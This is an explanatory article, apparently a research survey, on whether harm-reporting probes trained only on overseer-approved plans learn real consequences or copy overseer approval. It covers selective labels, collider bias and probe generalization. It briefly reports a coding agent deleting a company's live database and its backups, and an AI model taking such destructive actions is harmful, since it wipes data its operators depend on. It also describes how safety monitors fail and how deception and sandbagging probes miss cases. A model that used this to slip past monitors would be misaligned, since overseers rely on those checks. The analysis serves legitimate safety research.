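# Harm reporters trained only on approved plans: do they learn consequences or overseer approval?

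## What is a harm reporter, and why do only approved plans get outcome labels?

A harm reporter is a component of an AI system that reads the system's internal prediction of what a plan will do and estimates whether the plan will cause one particular harm, such as the permanent loss of customer data. The obvious way to train one is on plans that have run, each labeled with whether the harm followed. Plans run only after a person or an automatic filter approves them, so only approved plans get these labels. This raises the suspicion that the reporter will drift toward predicting what people think of a plan rather than what the plan does.

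No published experiment appears to have trained a harm reporter on an AI agent's approved plans and then tested it on the rejected ones. Arguments about whether such a reporter would learn consequences or overseer approval rest on derivations, experiments with probes in language models, and studies of decisions by doctors, lenders and judges. Harm reporters do exist, mostly in robotics.

### World models and probes

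A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes two steps. The model first compresses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. From that state and a candidate action, it then predicts the next internal state and anything else the designers ask for, such as a reward or a safety cost. By repeating the second step with each predicted state and the next action, the model can simulate a whole plan without carrying it out. A planner can compare many candidate plans this way and pick one.

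The internal state is a long list of numbers, and nobody can see danger in it by looking. Hence the probe: a small classifier that someone trains to read one fact from the state, leaving the world model itself unchanged. The simplest kind is a weighted sum,

r(X) = σ(w·X + b)

where X is the internal state that the reporter reads, w and b are the weights that training sets, and σ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A designer can instead bolt a second output "head" onto the predictor so that the two share most of their computation, which is the arrangement that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, called a reporter.

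Asking the model whether a plan is safe may not be enough, partly because its output can leave out information that its internal state contains. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, built pairs of agent transcripts with identical messages and an identical final action, differing only in the description of the tool that the agent called. Three guard models (language models that label content as safe or unsafe) did no better than chance at scoring the unsafe transcript higher. Linear probes reading the guards' internal states got up to 94% of the pairs right. The probes read transcripts of actions already chosen, so this result supports reading safety information from a model's internal state, but not using that state to forecast harm.

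The closest thing to a working harm reporter is a robot's grasp monitor. In Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi's *ContactGuard* (2026), a robot arm tries to grasp a cup, a box, a pencil or a towel. Half a second before the gripper closes, a world model predicts the internal state half a second after it closes. A linear probe turns that prediction into a probability that the grasp will fail, and the robot aborts if the probability is above a threshold. The researchers fitted the probe on labelled grasps from a set of roughly 250 per task.

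Zheng and colleagues score the monitor by AUROC, the usual measure for detectors. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen failed grasp a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. The cup task had 25 failures and 25 successes, which makes 625 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.96 means that the probe ranked about 600 of them correctly. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that failures tend to score lower than successes. The four tasks ranged from 0.90 to 0.97. When the researchers gave the probe the current state instead of the predicted one, AUROC on the cup task dropped to 0.83, so the forecast improved the ranking. AUROC depends on which cases are included, so a reporter can rank one set of plans very well and another badly.

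A planner can also use probes to discard plans before anyone proposes them for execution. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm pushed a cube across a grid with a forbidden square. Probes read the cube's position from the predicted states, and the planner dropped any push predicted to end in an illegal position. The arm complied with the rule in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as with the same planner without this check.

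A harm reporter cannot recover a danger that the world model does not represent. Wang and colleagues point out that a state good enough for predicting reward may lack the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested language models as predictors of what computer and household agents would do next. The predictors could have respectable overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky cases, and their forecasts were less reliable further ahead. The more interesting case is when the state contains the information but the reporter may still fail to use it.

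### From proposal to label

Between a plan and a training example there are five steps.

1. The planner proposes a plan and the world model predicts its results. X is the part of that internal prediction that the reporter reads.
2. The overseer, meaning the person or automatic filter that can stop the plan, decides whether it may run. This decision is the foresight verdict, A. Approval is A = 1 and rejection is A = 0.
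3. An approved plan runs. A rejected plan does not, and its record ends there.
4. Someone, or some monitoring program, looks at what happened and records whether the approved plan caused the harm. This record is the hindsight label, L, which is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm.
5. Training adjusts the reporter until r(X) comes as close as it can to L, over the plans that have an L.

Another variable, Y, is whether the plan causes the harm if it runs, whether or not anyone notices. Y never enters the data directly, and the record L can differ from it. For example, a loss that nobody discovers has Y = 1 and L = 0.

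A rejected plan presumably has a Y too, which is the outcome it would have had if it had run. This assumes that the outcome depends on whether the plan runs, not on how it was approved. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses the same assumption for human decisions. The assumption can fail, for example when an overseer approves a plan with misgivings and then changes the outcome by watching it closely and stopping it halfway.

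In symbols, training minimises

Σ loss(r(Xᵢ), Lᵢ), summed over the plans i with Aᵢ = 1.

The verdict appears in that expression only as a condition of entry. The reporter's target is L.

The share of cases without outcome labels depends on how often the overseer rejects what is proposed, and in practice this varies widely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans. Nearly every single-action request can therefore get an outcome label, while more than a third of plans cannot, at least in the form proposed.

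A high approval rate is no sign that the approved cases are safe, either. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, each with one plainly dangerous command planted among the requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and an automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Put the filter in the person's place and a different set of actions runs, so a different set of outcomes becomes available for training. (In the study itself nothing dangerous ever ran. It yields verdicts and no outcomes.)

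*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this situation its name. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases have an observed outcome. In the standard example, bail, the court finds out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them.

The missing outcomes prevent checks on only one kind of disagreement, as D'Amour learned while helping a small-loans company test software against its loan officers. When an officer granted a loan that the software would have refused, the company could use the repayments to see which decision was right. When an officer refused a loan that the software would have granted, there were no repayments to check. Similarly, running an approved plan can show whether a harm reporter was right to raise an alarm about it, but if the reporter clears a plan that the overseer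 rejected, there is no outcome to check that judgment against.

Sometimes an easy way to learn the outcome of a rejected plan is to carry it out anyway. To evaluate their grasp monitor, Zheng and colleagues needed to know what would have happened in the attempts it flagged to abort, so the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open and then continued. This is acceptable when the robot is grasping a cup, but much less acceptable when a plan might erase a hospital's records.

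### Three things a reporter could learn

Suppose an agent manages a company's servers, and the harm is permanent loss of customer data. A trained reporter might track any of three quantities.

A **consequence reporter** tracks Y. Its score is high when the plan would destroy customer data.

A **verdict reporter** tracks A. Its score is high when the overseer would refuse the plan.

An **evaluation simulator** predicts the label that evaluators would give in hindsight if the plan ran. The name follows *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that simulates the evaluation mechanism instead of reporting honestly. Christiano and colleagues had earlier called it the human simulator.

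Four imaginary plans show where the three part ways. "Harm" in the last three columns means a high score.

| Plan | A | Y | L | Consequence reporter | Verdict reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the live customer database | 0 | 1 | none | harm | harm | harm |
| Run an alarming bulk delete that touches only scratch copies | 0 | 0 | none | no harm | harm | no harm |
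| Run a routine clean-up that follows a link into live storage; customers complain the next day | 1 | 1 | 1 | harm | no harm | harm |
| Run the same clean-up, but the lost files are ones that nobody ever opens | 1 | 1 | 0 | harm | no harm | no harm |

The verdict reporter and the evaluation simulator both predict human judgment, but they fail in different ways. The verdict reporter predicts the foresight verdict, which is based on how a plan looks before it runs, while the evaluation simulator predicts the hindsight label, which is based on evidence of what the plan did. The evaluation simulator is right about the bulk delete, where the verdict reporter gives a false alarm, and it catches a loss from the first clean-up that the verdict reporter misses. It goes wrong only where the evaluators would, as with the files that nobody opens. Training on hindsight labels can penalize a reporter for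 copying the overseer's mistakes, but not for copying the evaluators' mistakes, because the labels contain them.

The same distinction arises in chatbot training. *RLHS* (2025) contrasts the rating a user gives right after receiving a chatbot's shopping advice with the rating the user gives after learning whether the purchase met their need. Both are human judgments of the same advice, but training on the immediate rating can reward the chatbot for manipulating the user's expectations. *RLHS* therefore proposes collecting feedback after a simulated outcome.

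Foresight verdicts and hindsight labels are easy to mix in one test set. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automatic filter let through 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. These came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or the action was flagged afterwards. Using both sources is sensible for finding dangerous actions, but the score would be hard to interpret as a test of what a reporter had learned, because part of it would measure agreement with foresight verdicts and part agreement with hindsight labels.

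A verdict reporter can still be useful. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a model trained to predict judges' decisions, not defendants' behavior, that did better at reducing crime than the judges. According to the review, this suggests that judges give too much weight to striking details and respond to noise. A model of their usual decisions would presumably smooth out some of that, but it could not correct for a danger that judges routinely overlook. The model also learned directly from verdicts, which exist for every defendant, jailed or released, whereas a harm reporter learns from outcomes, which exist only for approved plans.

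### A thousand plans

Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. The server agent proposes 1,000 plans.

Of these, 300 look dangerous because they contain, for example, mass deletions or commands aimed at the live database. The overseer rejects all 300. If they had run, 180 would have destroyed customer data and 120 would have done no damage.

The other 700 look fine, and the overseer approves them all. Of these, 70 destroy customer data through a fault that the overseer misses, such as the link from a scratch folder into live storage. The world model represents the link, so X contains that information for a reporter to use. Suppose also that all 70 losses are discovered, so that L equals Y for every plan that has an L.

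| | Plans | Would cause harm | Outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look dangerous, rejected | 300 | 180 (60%) | 0 |
| Look fine, approved | 700 | 70 (10%) | 700 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 700 |

The training set therefore holds 700 labels, 70 of them positive. Harm occurs in 10% of the plans in the training set but 25% of all plans, and 180 of the 250 harmful plans have no label. No real overseer is this consistent. A less consistent one would approve a few dangerous-looking plans whose outcomes could then be recorded, so the clean split is the harder case.

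The overseer in this example is a fairly good judge. It rejected 72% of the harmful plans and approved 84% of the harmless ones (630 of 750). If rejection counts as a harm score of 1 and approval as 0, its AUROC is the average of those two rates, 0.78. This is the probability that a random harmful plan scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Nobody running the system could calculate it, because it depends on the outcomes of 300 plans that never ran.

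## Does training on approved plans alone reward copying the overseer?

A few lines of algebra show that training on approved plans alone does not reward copying the overseer if three assumptions hold. The first is that the hindsight labels are true, so L = Y. The second is that training leaves out the rejected plans instead of giving them a filled-in label such as "rejected, therefore harmful". The third is that the overseer uses no information about a plan that X does not contain. The third assumption is the most doubtful, because a person reviewing a plan often has information that the world model lacks.

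The assumption requires only that, among plans with the same X, the overseer approves the harmful ones as often as the harmless ones. The overseer doesn't have to use X well, so a biased overseer satisfies the assumption, and so does one who decides by tossing a coin.

### Selection does not bias the target

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an approved plan causes harm:

P(Y=1 | X, A=1) = P(Y=1 | X) · P(A=1 | X, Y=1) / P(A=1 | X)

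Under the third assumption, P(A=1 | X, Y=1) equals P(A=1 | X). The two cancel, which leaves

P(Y=1 | X, A=1) = P(Y=1 | X)

For example, suppose 20 of 100 plans with the same X would cause harm. The overseer cannot tell the plans apart and approves 30. On average, 6 of those 30 will be harmful, which is again 20%.

Probes are usually trained with log loss, which is −ln r for a harmful plan and −ln(1 − r) for a harmless one. Among plans with the same X, the average loss is lowest when r equals the fraction that cause harm. So a flexible enough reporter with enough data learns to output P(Y=1 | X), which is what a consequence reporter should output. The overseer's preferences affect how many examples the reporter gets for each X, but not the correct output for that X.

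If P(A=1 | X) is zero, the formula divides by zero and is undefined. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) state the same two conditions for lending data. They call the first "selection on observables" and the second "positivity", which means that every kind of case must have some chance of approval.

### Copying the verdict costs the reporter

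Every plan in the training set has A = 1, so a verdict reporter gives all 700 approved plans in the running example the same low score and misses all 70 harms. The best single score is 0.10, the harm rate, which gives an average log loss of 0.33 per plan, compared with 0.47 for a confident "safe" score of 0.01. A reporter that reads the link into live storage can bring the loss close to zero.

The verdict reporter has an AUROC of 0.5 on the approved plans, because it gives them all the same score. Over all 1,000 plans its AUROC would be 0.78, the same as the overseer's. Agreeing with the overseer therefore gives a reporter no advantage on the training set.

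A plan is labeled "harmful" only if the overseer approved it and it then did damage, so every "harmful" label marks an overseer error. "Error" may be too harsh if the overseer knowingly accepted a small risk, but the verdict still failed to separate that plan from the harmless ones. Each of these labels trains the reporter to raise its harm score on a plan that the overseer approved.

Training on approved plans rewards the reporter for matching how often plans cause harm, even if the overseer is more suspicious of some approved plans than others. Suppose the overseer is less consistent and approves 30 of the 300 dangerous-looking plans at random. About 18 of the 30 cause harm, so the reporter learns that dangerous-looking plans cause harm 60% of the time. It now resembles the overseer, but 60% is also the true rate. If most of the 30 had turned out harmless, training would have lowered the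 score no matter how much the overseer disliked them.

Seventy positive labels may well be enough to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. Compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives, adding a large pool of negatives (1,750 ordinary emails, or 340 honest answers) raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, and an overseer's mistakes could be of many kinds, with only a few examples of each.

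### What happens where approval never happens

The overseer in the example rejects all 300 dangerous-looking plans, so positivity fails for them. This is normal when the decision-maker is competent. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to those who are ineligible.

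A toy reporter shows how much freedom this leaves. Let X contain two numbers: *link*, which is 1 if the plan follows a link into live storage, and *alarm*, which is 1 if the plan looks dangerous. Suppose that none of the rejected plans involves a link. The reporter is

r = σ(10 · link + w · alarm − 5)

Since *alarm* is 0 for every approved plan, the weight w has no effect on any of the 700 labeled scores.

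| w | 70 harmful approved plans | 630 harmless approved plans | 300 rejected plans | AUROC on the 700 | AUROC on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| −10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

No test on labeled plans can distinguish the reporters with w = +10, w = 0 and w = −10. With w = +10, the reporter flags all 300 rejected plans as harmful, as the overseer did, but 120 of these are false alarms. With w = 0, it flags none of the 300 and misses 180 harms. With w = −10, its ranking over all plans is worse than chance.

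If the data do not determine w, the training method will. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the error times the input, and here the input is always zero, so w keeps its initial value. Penalizing large weights, a common practice, pulls w to 0. A linear probe trained in the ordinary way would therefore give "wipe the live customer database" a score of 0.01, which is a serious failure but the opposite of copying the overseer.

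Pretraining can lead to the opposite outcome. If the reporter starts as a language model that already associates mass deletion with danger, w starts out positive, and without a weight penalty none of the 700 examples lowers it. The result could look a lot like a verdict reporter, but the reporter would have kept a habit that training never tested rather than learned one that training rewarded.

A reporter has a good chance of extrapolating correctly if the world model represents a subtle fault and a blatant wipe as leading to the same result. Suppose X also contains a number, *loss*, which is 1 when customer data is missing from the predicted end state. Among approved plans *loss* and *link* always agree, so a penalty on squared weights gives them equal weights, say 5 each. The 180 harmful rejected plans then score 0.5, while the 120 harmless ones score 0.01. The harmful plans score below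 the familiar fault's 0.99, but every one of them still ranks above every harmless plan.

### How real probes extrapolate

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this freedom underspecification in their paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Models are underspecified when they do equally well on data like their training data but behave differently elsewhere. Recent experiments on language-model probes show the effect clearly, although none involves an overseer. In those experiments, the researchers chose which kinds of data to leave out of training.

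In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained no very long prompts. One probe, which takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Another, which averages within short windows and takes the highest result, missed 9% of short attacks and 3% of those in very long prompts. When the researchers trained the first design on very long prompts, it missed only 1.3% of the attacks in them, but training took 22 times as much compute.

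The same pattern appears in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026). Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes to predict when a language model's answers are unreliable, and scored them so that 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Three probe designs tied at 0.63 on short answers when training and test data matched, but scored 0.35, 0.16 and −0.27 after training on several datasets from a different task.

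A natural suspicion is that the state simply lacks the needed information in the new setting. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, checked this for probes that detect deception. They trained one on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets:

| Test set | Trained on role-playing | Trained on the test set's own kind of data |
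|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Confirming insider trading when asked | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The state contained the necessary information, but the probe relied on the wrong part of it. Restricting the probe to between 8 and 15 well-chosen directions in the state, on average, recovered most of the lost AUROC, with its weights still fitted on role-playing alone. However, Yoo and Skapars found those directions using labels from the test sets. For a harm reporter, the equivalent labels are the outcomes of rejected plans, which are missing. Yoo and Skapars also tried having a language model pick the directions from descriptions of what each seemed to encode, without test labels. This closed 78% of the gap on the first dataset but only 25% on the third.

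How well a probe generalizes also depends on what it is trained to detect. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the other kinds. On real conversations, the median AUROC was 0.87 for detecting high-stakes situations, 0.75 for detecting replies that could injure someone, and 0.59 for detecting whether a reply followed the user's instruction. A probe for a specific harm, such as losing customer data, would presumably generalize better than one for a broad harm, such as "damage to the business", which can happen in many unrelated ways.

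Varied training data helps a great deal. *Latent Undertow* (2026) retrained probes on 28 of its 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out. The best average AUROC was 0.918, down from 0.998 on familiar data, a much smaller drop than most of those above. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes were fragile after standard training but reached about 0.98 on unseen writing styles once the training set covered more styles. An overseer reduces variety in a particularly unhelpful way, because it removes the plans that look most dangerous.

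These experiments show that extrapolation is unreliable, but not which way it errs. Two other results point in different directions. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less familiar, predictions often drifted toward the single value that best fits the training labels when the input is ignored. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms largely determined the output. For the server agent, that value is the harm rate among approved plans, 0.10. A reporter that behaved this way would give the rejected plans scores of about 0.10 when 60% of them are harmful, and none would reach an alarm threshold of 0.5. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that a plausible middling score arouses less suspicion than an extreme one.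 The finding applies better to an output head trained as part of a deep network than to a linear probe, which extends its straight line.

A harm reporter could also err in the other direction, by flagging plans that only sound harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A harm reporter with the same weakness would condemn the bulk delete that touches only scratch copies, and so would agree with the overseer. Selecting only approved plans would not have caused that agreement, but it would not have corrected it either, because the bulk delete has no outcome to train on.

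The usual checks do not reveal any of this. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 83,311 referrals to a child-abuse hotline, where the county learns the outcome only if a call worker sends the case for investigation. In one experiment, they altered the data so that call workers correctly screened out a large share of the cases. A model trained on the investigated cases did badly on the screened-out ones, but its results on investigated cases did not show this. In the unaltered data, the model mostly agreed with the workers about the cases they confidently screened out. Coston and colleagues ran a simulation based on 7,414 applications to an Australian bank and likewise found that testing only on funded loans overstated the AUROC of models trained only on funded loans.

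### Specializing in what the overseer misses

The discussion so far assumes that the reporter has enough capacity to fit all its training data. Limited capacity adds a separate problem. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023), ordinary training on one population can give the best predictor for another if the model family contains the true relationship. If the family is too simple, the model will make errors somewhere, and where it makes them depends on the training data.

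Imagine a reporter that can use only one feature, *link* or *alarm*, and sets the best possible score for each value of that feature. Its average log loss is:

| Feature | On the 700 approved plans | On all 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| *link* | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| *alarm* | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The reporter does better using *alarm*, the feature the overseer relies on, when it is trained on outcomes for every plan, but *link*, which the overseer overlooks, becomes the better choice if only approved plans have outcomes. Training on approved plans alone has therefore moved the reporter away from the overseer's judgment in this example.

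The standard remedy is to multiply each example's loss by the inverse of its probability of approval, 1/P(A=1 | X), which gives more weight to kinds of cases that rarely enter the training set. This works if the overseer approves one dangerous-looking plan in ten, because each approved one then counts ten times. If the overseer approves none, the training set contains no dangerous-looking plans to reweight.

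Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) produced this specialization on purpose in *Learning to Complement Humans*, by training models together with a rule for when to consult a person. When the rule sends a case to the person, the model's own prediction on it barely affects the loss, so training mostly improves the model's predictions on the other cases. Dropping rejected plans from training has a stronger version of the same effect, because the reporter's predictions on them do not affect the loss at all.

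One task was finding breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region containing 10% of the images. A model trained in the ordinary way had an error rate of 29% in that region. The jointly trained model made no errors there, but it made more errors in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. There were only 127 images, so these rates are uncertain. On a larger task, classifying galaxies, joint training reduced the combined loss from errors and human queries by an average of 39% for a one-layer model but only about 9% for two-layer models. This fits the idea that specialization matters most when a model has little capacity.

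Whether specialization is a fault depends on how the reporter is used. The *link* reporter is close to ideal when it checks the plans that the server agent's overseer approves. The overseer stops the 180 obvious harms, the reporter stops the 70 subtle ones, and the only errors are the overseer's 120 false alarms. If the same reporter replaces the overseer, it lets all 180 obvious harms through.

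## What if the overseer knew something the reporter cannot see?

Training on approved plans leaves the reporter's target unbiased only if the overseer uses no information about a plan that X lacks. Real reviewers often have such information. For example, a person deciding whether the server agent may delete a folder can phone the team that owns it, or remember that a colleague tested a backup last week, and the world model's prediction may include none of this. When such information is relevant to harm, training on approved plans makes the reporter's scores wrong even if every outcome label is correct.

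In a version of the server example with different numbers, the agent proposes 1,000 plans that delete data. Of these, 200 have a tested backup, and 2% of those would cause permanent loss. The other 800 have no tested backup, and 50% of those would cause permanent loss. The overseer checks for a backup and approves a deletion only if there is one. X records that a plan deletes data but not whether there is a backup. The agent also proposes 1,000 ordinary plans, of which 5% are harmful, and the overseer approves all 1,000.

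| | Plans | Would cause harm | Approved | Harmful among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions with a tested backup | 200 | 4 (2%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| Deletions without one | 800 | 400 (50%) | 0 | none observed |
| All deletions | 1,000 | 404 (40.4%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| Ordinary plans | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |

The reporter cannot distinguish one deletion from another, so it gives them all the same score. Training drives that score to 0.02, while ordinary plans get 0.05. The reporter therefore rates deletions as less than half as dangerous as ordinary plans, when they are eight times as dangerous. Its AUROC is 0.55 on the approved plans and 0.25 on all 2,000 plans. Swapping the two scores would raise the AUROC on all 2,000 to 0.75.

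Here the training set contains 200 deletions, all correctly labeled, so this failure doesn't come from the reporter having to extrapolate, as it would if the overseer never approved a dangerous-looking plan. Collecting more plans under the same overseer would only bring the estimate closer to 2%.

A reporter could realistically miss facts about backups. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The backups were on the same storage volume, so they were deleted too (Jacobs, 2026, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*). The same command would have done much less damage if a recent backup had been stored elsewhere.

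### What the score means

The training itself worked correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a model trained on selective labels estimates P(Y=1 | X, A=1), not P(Y=1 | X). The reporter's 2% is therefore the correct rate of harm for deletions that a better-informed reviewer would approve, but its designers had in mind the rate for deletions whether or not the reviewer would approve them.

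A score of 2% is exactly right if the reporter checks the overseer's approvals, but too low by a factor of 20 if it replaces the overseer. An operator might see that the reporter's scores match the harm rates on thousands of labeled plans and conclude that human review is redundant. But the scores are accurate only because somebody is checking for backups. Without that review, the 800 deletions that have no backup would go ahead, and 400 of them would destroy data.

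The overseer's extra information has this effect only if it bears on harm. An overseer who checks for backups before approving a plan can distort the reporter's training, because backups affect how much harm the plan would do. Rejecting more plans when in a bad mood would not distort it.

### Collider bias

Epidemiologists call this mechanism collider bias. A collider is a variable that two other variables both influence. If an analysis includes only cases with one value of the collider, the two influences can become associated even though they are unrelated in the whole population. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear infections and throat infections occur independently, clinic patients without an ear infection are more likely to have a throat infection, since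 they came for some other reason. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* notes that if the two variables are already associated, restricting the analysis in this way changes the strength of the association.

For the server agent, the collider is approval, which depends on whether a plan deletes data and whether there is a backup. Suppose 20% of deletions and 20% of ordinary plans have a tested backup. Among approved plans, every deletion has a backup, but still only 20% of ordinary plans do. Looking only at approved plans therefore creates a correlation between deletion and backups, and backups are associated with low harm.

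The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, derive it for patients whom doctors choose to test, but the algebra is the same for plans that an overseer chooses to approve. Among plans with the same X, let

- π be the fraction that would cause harm,
- a be the probability that the overseer approves a harmful one, P(A=1 | X, Y=1),
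- b be the probability that the overseer approves a harmless one, P(A=1 | X, Y=0).

In this notation, the earlier formula for approved plans and its counterpart for harmless ones are

P(Y=1 | X, A=1) = π · a / P(A=1 | X)

P(Y=0 | X, A=1) = (1 − π) · b / P(A=1 | X)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(A=1 | X) and leaves the odds of harm among approved plans:

odds(harm | X, approved) = π/(1 − π) · a/b

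The same steps with the probabilities of rejection give

odds(harm | X, rejected) = π/(1 − π) · (1 − a)/(1 − b)

If the overseer knows nothing relevant beyond X, then a = b and selection does not change the odds of harm. The overseer approves 4 of the 404 harmful deletions (a = 0.010) and 196 of the 596 harmless ones (b = 0.329). The odds of harm before selection are 404/596, or 0.68. Multiplying by a/b, or 0.030, gives odds of 0.020 among the approved deletions, which is a harm rate of 2%. For the rejected deletions, the multiplier is 1.48, which gives odds of 1 and a harm rate of 50%.

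Selection reverses a ranking when the distortion is larger than the real difference. The true harm rate of deletions is 35.4 percentage points higher than that of ordinary plans. Selection lowers the apparent rate for deletions by 38.4 points and leaves the rate for ordinary plans unchanged, so deletions look safer than ordinary plans. A distortion smaller than 35.4 points would still understate the danger of deletions, but it would not reverse the order.

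### Heart attacks that the electrocardiogram misses

Schubert and colleagues studied a medical version of the problem. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows some heart attacks clearly and others hardly at all. Doctors decide which patients to send for a definitive test using symptoms and blood results that a model reading only the ECG does not receive.

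In their simulation, a number X from 0 to 1 represents how alarming the ECG looks. The disease has a visible form, which becomes more likely as X rises, and a hidden form, which is unrelated to X and makes up 70% of cases. The doctors can also see a clinical sign, which is present in 90% of patients with the hidden form and 10% of everyone else. Under what the researchers call fully targeted testing, doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. They test 5% of patients without it when X is 0, rising steadily to 90% when X is 1.

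Putting these settings into the odds formula gives the following probabilities of disease at the two extremes:

| | Most reassuring ECG (X = 0) | Most alarming ECG (X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

Patients with a reassuring ECG rarely get tested unless they have the clinical sign, so most of those tested have the hidden form. Even a model that predicts disease perfectly among tested patients will therefore rate a reassuring ECG as more dangerous than an alarming one. Among untested patients, however, an alarming ECG is four times as dangerous as a reassuring one.

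Schubert and colleagues calculated the AUROC of this ideal score among untested patients and got 0.38, clearly worse than chance. Better training could not have helped, because they computed the score from the known probabilities instead of fitting it to data. When they shifted testing gradually from random to fully targeted, AUROC dropped below 0.5 about 60% of the way along. With fully targeted testing, it dropped below 0.5 once the hidden form made up about 35–40% of cases. Reversing the ranking required both selective testing and a hidden form of the disease. A score trained to predict only the visible form stayed above chance throughout.

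The researchers then used records from a hospital emergency department. In 2,437 visits, the patient went on to cardiac catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. In 65,854 visits, the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test. The researchers trained three large ECG models on only the catheterized patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUROC was 0.740–0.770. Untested patients have no such label, so the researchers checked the models' scores against major cardiovascular events, including deaths, in the next 30 days. Among untested patients, AUROC was 0.381–0.478, which means that those the models rated as higher risk tended to do better.

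If hidden disease is the cause, models should hold up better when their target is visible in the ECG. To test this, Schubert and colleagues trained separate models for different diagnoses on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, where every patient in the dataset had had their heart's arteries imaged. They then applied the models to the untested patients at the first hospital. The middle column below shows how well each model detected its diagnosis in Chongqing, a rough guide to how visible that diagnosis is in the ECG.

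| Diagnosis the model learned | AUROC for that diagnosis, Chongqing | AUROC for 30-day events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with the ECG pattern called ST elevation | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack from a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome (heart attack or unstable angina) | 0.648 | 0.517 |
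| Unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG | 0.618 | 0.310 |

The three heart-attack models kept an AUROC of 0.680–0.709, but the unstable-angina model ranked patients backwards. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth that this model scored lowest had a major event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

A 30-day event is an imperfect stand-in for a missed heart attack, because some missed attacks lead to no event and some events have other causes. The fall from 0.740–0.770 to 0.381–0.478 therefore reflects changes in both the patients and the outcome. The unstable-angina model also ranked 30-day events backwards among catheterized patients (0.402), so the move to untested patients can't explain the whole reversal for that model. Part of it may come from the labels, because heart-attack patients count as negative examples for that model. The simulation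 shows that the mechanism can reverse a ranking, and the hospital data are consistent with the mechanism but don't isolate its effect.

### Why weighting on X does not help

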